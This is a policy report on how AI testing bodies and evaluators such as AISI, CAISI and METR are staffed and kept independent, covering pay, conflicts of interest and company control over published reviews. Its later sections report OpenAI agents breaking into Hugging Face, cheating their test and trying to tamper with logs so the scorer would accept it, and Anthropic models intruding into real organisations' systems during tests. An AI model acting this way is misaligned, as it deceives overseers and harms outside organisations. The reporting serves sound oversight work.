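Schedule A is a set of exceptions to competitive hiring. One lets agencies fill a "critical hiring need" for 30 days, which they can extend once for another 30. Another lets them set up exchange programmes with industry and appoint people for up to four years. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, can create further exceptions without asking Congress, so expanding Schedule A would be the easiest way for an administration to bring more company staff into government.

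The same office announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, a programme to place about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in federal agencies for two years. Its private partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, which agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards. The government, not the companies, pays the participants, but some will hope to join one of the partners. The programme serves many agencies, and OpenAI's part in it is not evidence that the company has staff at CAISSI.

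Conflict-of-interest rules depend on a person's formal status as well as on what the person does. An agency can designate someone a "special government employee" if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year. Special government employees face looser rules and can keep an outside salary while the government pays them. The rules for employees generally do not apply to independent contractors. A researcher who owns shares in a frontier company could therefore face strict, moderate or few restrictions for much the same work, depending on how the government hires them.

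LawAI recommends using this flexibility in emergencies, when finding a specialist within days may matter more than removing every conflict. It also proposes a reserve corps of experts whom the government has vetted in advance. The case for looser rules is much weaker for routine oversight. A regulator knows that companies will release new models next year, so it has time to hire permanent staff and let them sell their shares.

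### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its testing centre, then called CAISI, but dropped him within days. The Associated Press story on ABC News says that the centre hired and then fired him. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

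The trade publication MeriTalk relays a more specific explanation from The Washington Post, which reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". If the Post's account is right, the administration would not let a former Anthropic employee run the tests of frontier models, even though the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's newest model, Mythos Preview.

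The reported reason was Anthropic's quarrel with the government, which is a poor guide to whether a former employee would have been too lenient with the company or too harsh, though either might well have been true. If officials judge candidates by their past employer's current standing with the White House, those from a company in favour may face little scrutiny. Researchers at a company out of favour may decide not to apply, and few other people know how its models work.

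The usual remedy is recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions involving a particular company. Recusal would have left Burns with little to do, because the centre's only announced testing agreements with American developers at the time were with Burns's two former employers.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Axios reported that Fall resigned in July after three months, though a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had just become head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director. Neither came from a frontier company, which avoids the problem that reportedly ended Burns's appointment but leaves the director more dependent on others to judge developers' claims about their models.

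### What an insider adds, and for how long

Irving's account of joining AISI suggests what an insider can contribute. At a meeting beforehand, Irving asked what there would be to work on if the institute already had evaluations covered. Someone asked Irving the same question, and Irving filled a whiteboard with topics. Much of the resulting work concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They cover models ranging from those too weak to cause severe harm to those whose own aims might be dangerous. An outsider would probably have taken longer to learn to do this.

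A former employee's main advantage in dealing with AI companies is knowing what to ask for. They may know which internal tests a developer usually runs, who keeps the results and how a model changes between an early checkpoint and its release. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from revealing what a former employer did, but not from asking the company for a list of its tests. The company may also be less inclined to give a vague answer to someone who used to attend its meetings.

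An insider's knowledge can improve a regulator's judgments even when it comes with some bias. On the 0-to-1 risk scale used earlier, a regulator's expected loss is the square of its average bias plus the variance of its other errors. Suppose that a team without insiders is right on average but has a typical error of 0.2, so its expected loss is 0.04. An insider helps the team ask better questions, which halves the typical error to 0.1, but makes its judgments 0.1 too lenient on average. The expected loss falls to 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. The insider would reduce the loss as long as the bias stayed below about 0.17.

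These numbers are invented, and the government should tolerate less bias than they imply if leniency could lead to a catastrophe. The age of an insider's knowledge also matters in the formula. If the knowledge goes out of date, the typical error returns to 0.2, but the bias may remain, in which case the loss rises to 0.05, which is worse than with no insider.

Secondees have the most current knowledge but also the closest ties, because the company still employs them and may decide their next promotion. A permanent hire's ties to a former employer probably weaken over time, as does the value of what they know about it. Leung left OpenAI in 2023, long before it built the models AISI tests today. Much of what such people learned, such as how developers make decisions under commercial pressure, remains useful, but the institute needs new recruits to tell it how companies train their current models.

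Hiring from several companies helps balance loyalties, because a former OpenAI researcher has little reason to protect Google and may even be too hard on it. Hiring this way does less to prevent cultural capture, since people from rival companies often share assumptions about which risks are serious and how fast development must go. AISI's staff from universities and the security services can question those assumptions, but only if they have enough technical knowledge to challenge a colleague who has trained a frontier model.

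### Recusal, divestment and waiting periods

Conflicts of interest from shares are the easiest to measure. If an official held $2 million of shares in a frontier company, and a decision to delay its next model cut their value by 5%, the official would lose $100,000, about 60% of the highest salary a federal expert could earn in 2025. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares or options spread over several years. American ethics officials treat these as a potential conflict as soon as the employee gets them, even if the employee can't sell them yet.

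Selling the shares, or divestment, removes that incentive. The government can reasonably require it of someone who takes a permanent job, though it can be expensive if the person gives up unvested shares. Hardly anyone would agree to it for a posting of a few weeks. A company could help by letting the shares vest early, but this might break the ban on outside pay for government work, unless the person is a special government employee. Companies might also use early vesting to reward employees for taking government posts, so officials would need to know about any such arrangement.

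Recusal places no burden on the official, but it wastes the knowledge the government hired them for. A former Anthropic engineer who stays away from Anthropic's models can't help with the models they know best. Recusal also works badly for general rules. An official who never helps test an OpenAI model may still help set the risk threshold for every developer, including OpenAI. A small change to that threshold could matter more to the company than any single test. Because there are so few frontier companies, almost every general decision affects each of them.

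Former employees who have sold their shares could write the questions for their old company while others judge the answers. This would keep most of the benefit of their inside knowledge and reduce the influence of old loyalties on the verdict. Whoever judges the answers would have to check for missing questions, since a former employee could protect the company by leaving one out.

Waiting periods create a similar problem. American ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A year is a reasonable time for loyalty to fade, but AI companies can release new models much sooner. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in under five months, so a recruit who waited a year might never have worked on the company's current models.

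None of these measures does much to reduce the influence of a possible future employer. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's AI adviser until July 2025, later joined Anthropic, a move that Darling criticised in an opinion piece for openDemocracy. Dean Ball, who helped to shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, went to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Officials who have sold all their shares and avoided every decision about a former employer may still hesitate to offend a company that could later hire them. Restrictions on work after government service can weaken that incentive, but LawAI warns that they may also deter experts from serving, especially for short periods. The restrictions are even harder to apply to secondees, who are expected to return to their employers.

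## Pay, recruitment and departures to AI companies

A safety researcher at a frontier company in London can earn about three times as much, before counting shares, as one doing similar work for the British government. This pay gap affects who applies to a public testing body and how long they stay, and it may affect how staff judge a company that could later hire them.

### What governments pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff at five levels. The table uses figures from its job advert for *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions.

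| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

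Staff receive the allowance in their normal pay and can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. It makes up almost half of the salary at level 7 but does not count towards their pension. In the main civil service scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's base salary to an annual pension, so four years at level 4 would add about £4,400 a year to a pension.

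The salary range for level 3 has not changed since at least April 2025, when an advert copied by the job site Jobijoba offered the same £65,000 to £75,000. AISI has since raised the base salary by £4,130, from £35,720, and cut the allowance by the same amount. This adds about £1,200 a year to the pension contribution but does not increase take-home pay.

In the United States, most federal salaries can't exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. In 2026 that limit was about $197,000, almost the same as AISI's £145,000. It also applies to the special rates agencies can get for jobs they struggle to fill. Agencies can exceed it with a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of salary for each year a recruit agrees to stay, for at most four years. For a small number of posts, they can also offer "critical position pay" of up to about $253,000, with approval from the Office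 of Personnel Management. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that fewer than 1% of people with PhDs in AI go into government.

The EU AI Office has hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents in function group IV, the EU's category for temporary staff with university degrees. Their basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 to €6,500 a month, depending on experience. Even the top of that range is below the lowest salary at AISI's level 4. People who move to Brussels from abroad usually get an extra 16%, and staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax.

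AISI can compete on pay more easily with universities than with AI companies. In August 2026, the University of Oxford's *One Research Assistant (RA) Position* (2026) offered £35,681 to £39,424 for work on AI safety and security, about the same as AISI's level 3 base salary without the allowance. So AISI can offer a young academic a large pay rise, while a company researcher would usually have to take a pay cut. If pay alone decided who applied, AISI would recruit many people who had studied frontier models from outside the companies but few who had built them.

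### What companies pay

The highest published pay figures come from OpenAI's British subsidiary. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that it employed 110 people on average that year at a total cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026), citing The Guardian, splits most of this into £87 million of wages and £168 million of shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. The average total cost per person in 2024 was £1.1 million.

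These averages are a poor guide to a typical safety researcher's pay, because a few star researchers probably raise them considerably, while the London office's sales, marketing and government affairs staff probably lower them. Adverts for particular jobs are more useful. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* listed a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000, plus shares. By the middle of the year, a copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed a range of £260,000 to £370,000. The top of the range had risen by £100,000 within months, while AISI's pay had not changed.

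Anthropic pays more for some work that makes models more capable. The salary range in its *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026), for a role on a team that develops its next models, started at the same £260,000 but went up to £630,000. A public body may therefore have to compete with even higher salaries to hire someone who knows how companies train their newest models than to hire a safety researcher.

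Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026 (Wilson, *AI liquidity*, 2026). In October, Anthropic filed to list its shares on the stock market (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Fortune (2026) had reported in August that the company was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion and had more than 2,500 employees. The listing could make government recruitment harder, because staff whose shares have not yet vested would give up more by leaving. It could also make recruitment easier, because once employees can sell their shares, some will be rich enough not to mind a government salary.

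### The same kind of job over four years

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have both advertised London jobs for people who run experiments to test whether safety techniques work. AISI's advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, closed in June 2026 and was for a team that studies whether models hide their abilities or behave differently when observed. AISI expected to hire at level 4, or possibly level 5 for exceptional candidates. Anthropic's alignment researchers train models to get around safety techniques and measure how well the models succeed. A good candidate for one job could plausibly apply for the other.

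The table assumes no pay rises or promotions. It is based on AISI's salary table from August and uses the middle of each salary range unless otherwise noted.

| Job | Four years' salary | Employer's pension contribution | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, level 4 | £360,000 | £55,000 | None | £415,000 |
| AISI, level 5 | £440,000 | £71,000 | None | £511,000 |
| Anthropic, bottom of the range | £1,040,000 | Not counted | Not counted | £1,040,000 |
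| Anthropic, middle of the range | £1,260,000 | Not counted | Not counted | £1,260,000 |
| Anthropic, middle of the range, with an invented share award | £1,260,000 | Not counted | £800,000 | £2,060,000 |

Someone who chose a level 4 job at AISI over one in the middle of Anthropic's pay range would give up £845,000 over four years before tax, excluding shares. The gap is smaller after tax. At 2026–27 rates in England, a salary of £90,000 leaves about £63,000 after income tax and national insurance, and £315,000 leaves about £179,000, before employee pension contributions. That is a difference of about £116,000 a year, or £464,000 over four years.

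The adverts do not say how many shares a recruit would get, so the £800,000 in the last row is only an illustration. If the shares doubled in value, the total would be £2.86 million. If they became worthless, the researcher would still have earned three times as much as at AISI. Fortune reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. This suggests that the company worries about how its shares affect employees' motives.

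Early investors can give up far more money than employees. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, according to The New York Times. He called the choice "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. At that value, each £10,000 of his stake at the start of 2023 would have grown to about £2.25 million, ignoring dilution by new shares.

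### Hiring without open competition

AISI is at a disadvantage in hiring speed as well as salary. Top AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil service recruitment in Britain, where departments must normally hire on merit after a fair and open competition. A competition guards against patronage, but it takes time, and a candidate with an offer from Anthropic may not wait for the result.

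The law lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI approached the commission in 2024. The department that then housed AISI argued that the work was urgent and that nobody in government had the necessary skills. AISI and the commission then tried "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, as long as the type of job and the selection method met agreed conditions. The commission later increased the number of exemptions and offered the same approach to other organisations.

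The safeguards include several technical and behavioural interviews, regular reports to the commission, and checks that AISI keeps to the conditions. The commission also publishes every exemption it approves at Pay Band 2 (the grade of a civil service director) and above, so the published list will not normally include the researchers who test models. Interviews can keep out someone who isn't good enough, but they do not show whether the institute overlooked better candidates who had no friends there. If staff find recruits mainly among former colleagues, faster hiring could strengthen the institute's ties to the companies that many of its leaders came from.

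The commission does not give hiring times from before and after the change, so it is hard to know how much time AISI saved. Its ordinary process still has many steps. The advert for the biological models job, for example, listed a screening interview, a take-home test and three further interviews. The successful candidate would also need Developed Vetting, the highest common level of security clearance, which typically requires about ten years' residence in Britain. A Class Approval can do little about that requirement. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but someone who has spent their career in San Francisco may have to wait years before doing its most secret work.

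### Why people come, and how long they stay

Some AISI staff turned down company pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times, and some described their time there as a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, and at 25 was leading a team that attacks models' safeguards. Few companies would offer someone that age the chance to test the models of every leading developer. The institute also promises in its adverts access to models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish, and direct influence on government decisions.

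Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, came to value independence from companies more than he had expected. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalled that when he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. He now calls this a "bad take". Some experiments do need a company's models and computers, but he believes habit and groupthink confine company researchers to a narrow range of approaches. He also had influence quickly. Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

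Pay may therefore matter less to the people who join than the salary gap suggests. But researchers who want to influence AI safety can also work at a company or a charity, and AISI has to remain more attractive than both. It would lose much of its appeal if it no longer had pre-release access to models or if ministers stopped listening to it.

Irving left AISI after about two years to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He did not go back to a frontier company. 80,000 Hours introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems far more capable than people. Other researchers from AISI's alignment team joined him there, so the institute lost several alignment specialists at about the same time. Irving said he would continue to advise the institute.

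Yarin Gal, a former research director at AISI, is a professor at the University of Oxford, where his machine learning group, OATML, lists him as a current member. It is not clear when he left AISI. OATML also lists Davies as a PhD student, so AISI still has a personal link to Gal.

Other staff have left for a similar mix of destinations. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal, also stayed about two years before becoming head of a charity in October 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. AISI has had three directors in under three years, although the first, Oliver Ilott, left for a promotion within government, as Transformer reported.

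A few prominent departures aren't enough to establish a turnover rate, and junior researchers may leave for companies without press coverage. Some turnover is inevitable because exemptions from open competition let departments hire specialists only for a fixed period. If the institute has 100 technical staff who stay two years on average, it must replace 50 a year to remain the same size, or 25 a year if they stay four years. Rapid turnover gives a testing body recent knowledge of the companies, but the body also loses staff who remember what a company promised about its previous model.

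The American testing centre has changed leaders faster. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In 2026, Collin Burns led the centre, by then called CAISI, for four days and Chris Fall led it for three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Officials removed Burns, so higher pay would not have kept him.

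### Sunak and Clifford at Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Former British ministers needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking such a job. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found that Sunak had made no decisions specific to Anthropic, had never met the company alone, and had been out of office for 14 months. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It was more concerned that Anthropic might appear to gain unfair access to government during a debate about how to regulate AI.

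The committee set conditions on Sunak's work for Anthropic until two years after he left office. He could not lobby the British government for the company, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He could advise the company on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, but not where this would conflict with his time as prime minister. He said he would donate his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. This removes most of the financial temptation, but his advice is still as valuable to the company.

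Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year conditions ended in July 2026, ten months after the committee's letter. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date, and as an MP he still may not lobby for pay. The government closed the committee in October 2025 and divided its work between the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards and the Civil Service Commission. The Commission now oversees AISI's recruitment exemptions and the jobs senior officials take after leaving government.

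Matt Clifford's case was more serious because he planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, while working for Anthropic. He had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

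Officials had known about this since 31 July, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). They decided in August that Clifford could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. Anthropic announced his appointment on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter published by the House of Commons. On 6 September Clifford decided to step down from ARIA.

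Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. According to Stan, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Both accounts may be partly true. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports the committee chair's view that "questions remain".

McDonald let him stay as interim chair until 6 November, so the overlap continued after his resignation. For those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald gave no example in his reply, though he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

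Clifford's case shows a weakness in relying on departments to judge conflicts of interest privately. Officials considered the arrangement acceptable for a month, but it ended four days after MPs could see it. ARIA does not test frontier models, and there is no evidence that Clifford used his position to help Anthropic.

### Moves to companies in the United States, and the rules on leaving

Several members of the Biden administration went to Anthropic. Kelly joined after leaving the US AI Safety Institute, which had negotiated a testing agreement with the company while she was director. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, became the company's head of national security policy. On the Republican side, Dean Ball joined OpenAI after serving as a White House adviser.

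*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) argues that the industry uses such hires to get weak regulation and profitable contracts. Dardari wrote it for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Companies gain contacts and an understanding of how officials think, but a former official may also persuade a company to take the government's concerns seriously. A list of job moves can't show which effect is larger.

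American law restricts what former officials may do for a new employer more than whom they may work for. They can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally handled in office. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. The law generally allows former officials to advise their new colleagues behind the scenes from the first day. Before they leave, officials negotiating for a job must stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer's finances.

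EU officials must notify their institution of any new job they take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or set conditions if it conflicts with their recent work. Britain's rules cover civil servants as well as ministers, but departments themselves usually handle cases below the most senior grades. A tester who leaves AISI for OpenAI would therefore probably get far less public scrutiny than Sunak did, despite knowing much more about how the institute tests OpenAI's models.

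Time limits do not help when a company wants someone for general political experience. George Osborne, a former Conservative chancellor, joined OpenAI in December 2025, according to IT之家. He had left the Treasury almost a decade earlier.

### Evidence from patents, securities and banking

AI testing bodies are too new for a good statistical study of whether staff are lenient with companies they hope to join. Economists have studied the question at older agencies, with conflicting results.

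*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) examined decisions by American patent examiners, some of whom later joined law firms that file patent applications. The patent office assigns applications to examiners largely without regard to which firm filed them, so the researchers could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted between a tenth and a fifth more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that examiners were trying to improve their chances of being hired. Other inventors later cited the leniently granted patents less often, so the extra approvals probably did not reflect better applications.

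*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, who later joined firms that defend clients against it had tended to be tougher than their colleagues. The study covered 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured toughness by outcomes such as whether the SEC charged the chief executive and whether criminal proceedings followed. The exception was lawyers based in Washington, among whom there was some evidence of leniency.

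*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), used a large collection of online CVs to track moves between American banks and their regulators. Regulators lost more staff to the private sector in economic booms, and over time staff stayed for shorter periods, especially the better educated. Both hiring and departures rose when enforcement was intense. This fits better with what the study calls "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge to banks. It does not fit a simple bargain in which banks reward leniency with jobs. Regulators who plan to sell their knowledge have less reason to be lenient, but they may have a reason to prefer complicated rules.

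The studies' findings differ partly because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann observed how individual examiners treated their future employers. The SEC study measured how tough lawyers were on the companies they pursued, which were usually not the law firms that later hired them. Lucca and colleagues tracked staff movements but not individual decisions, so they could have missed a few corrupt bargains.

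The jobs also reward different behaviour. An ambitious patent examiner may try to please applicants, because patent law firms benefit directly from leniency and few outsiders will ever check the decision. SEC lawyers argue in court, and defence firms want people who have shown that they know how the SEC wins cases, so an ambitious SEC lawyer tries to beat defendants.

AI testing includes both kinds of work. A tester who breaks a company's safeguards demonstrates a skill the company would like to hire, so the hope of being hired should make that tester try harder. An official who decides whether an ambiguous result is alarming, or how strict a risk threshold should be, is more like the patent examiner. The company may be the only outsider that knows how lenient the decision was. There are also far fewer frontier companies than patent law firms, so offending one closes off a larger share of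 the best-paid jobs.

If a harsh finding reduces an official's chance of a company job by five percentage points, the four-year pay gap of £845,000 implies an expected loss of about £42,000, almost half a year's salary at level 4. If the finding instead impresses the company and raises the chance by five points, the official has an expected gain of the same amount. A testing body can influence which happens by publishing its methods and results wherever security allows. Other employers could then recognise good work even if the company resented it, and a lenient judgment would be harder to hide.

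## Private evaluators and standards bodies set up by companies

A government that can't hire enough testers might rely on third-party evaluators, specialists outside both the state and the AI companies who test models or audit a company's safety practices. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, and others are businesses, such as the consulting firm Accenture. So far, the company being evaluated has usually chosen the evaluator, decided what it may see and kept some control over what it publishes. An evaluator working on those terms may know far more than a regulator but be just as dependent on the company.

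### Who pays METR, and who edits it

METR tests what frontier models can do and assesses the risks they pose. Donations fund its work, and it does not accept them from employees of frontier companies. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times what CAISI receives in a year, though donors may spread the money over several years. METR acknowledges that the companies provide access and tokens, and a single large test can cost millions of dollars at list prices. A dispute with a company would therefore not end METR's income, but it would leave METR with much less to evaluate.

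METR now opens its reports by stating what the company was entitled to remove. The terms varied considerably in the second half of 2026.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face, August | Information about the incident, over six days at OpenAI | Some information | Nothing important beyond what the report notes |
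| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part, or the whole review | Nothing |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive non-public data | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review, which drew on the least information, was published uncut. Most of the best evidence in the November assessment was cut before publication, though the assessment drew on much more information. A company that shows an evaluator more has more to protect, so deeper access for METR does not give the public proportionately more information.

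A company could mislead readers more by blocking a whole review than by cutting parts of it, because readers might never learn that the review existed. Suppose METR wrote ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies blocked two of those three. The public would see eight reviews, seven of them favourable, and think that 88% of the models had passed when only 70% had. There is no public sign that a company has blocked a METR review.

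When METR can disclose that a company made cuts, readers can at least treat them as a possible warning. But readers can't infer much from Anthropic's November cuts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a plausible reason to withhold good news as well as bad.

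### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has repeatedly agreed with this conclusion without accepting all of the reasoning behind it.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found an error that Anthropic had missed, a missing answer counted as a "no". METR agreed with the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its verdict on the original alongside an updated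 one.

The October review covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that training is unlikely to have given them seriously harmful aims, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw the internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

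Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. This is a weak basis for confidence about later models, since new models tend to be more capable.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic might have produced a similarly reassuring report about a dangerous model. A regulator who saw only that Anthropic and the reviewers both judged the risk to be low would miss the most important part of the review, which is its doubt about the methods.

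Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This safeguard will matter more as models improve. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found vulnerabilities.

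Anthropic has since given METR more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). There is about one team member for every 400 Anthropic employees.

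Greater access allowed the November assessment to cover how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which AISI's directors worry about and outsiders normally can't measure. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic had written the threshold and judged its own models against it. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

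Outside scrutiny can also help before the outsiders have examined anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff preparing transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner, so hiring an evaluator can also create risks.

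### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let three outside researchers investigate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report ran to 91 pages. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to let them in.

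The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period in question, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They found that within four hours the agents had worked out a general way to cheat in their test. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. These findings are much more informative than a list of the systems the agents entered, and they would have been hard to reach without seeing the agents' reasoning.

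The investigators had little time to review the more than 70,000 messages the agents exchanged. Three people reading ten hours a day for all six days would have had about nine seconds per message, so the investigators must have relied on samples, searches or AI tools. The report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. That is reassuring about the editing, but a longer inquiry, or one that covered more dates, might still have reached different conclusions.

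### The dispute over personal ties

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to investigate these companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and METR has said it takes no money from frontier companies. People at the companies say AI research has always been a small community and former employees are well qualified to evaluate models.

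METR has answered the charge that one of its investigators was married to an OpenAI board member during the inquiry. A stricter conflict-of-interest rule would also cover the period before an appointment. American officials already face such a rule when they negotiate for a job, and evaluators could adopt a similar one for themselves and their spouses.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, but such a rule does nothing about friendships, which are the usual route to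 cultural capture.

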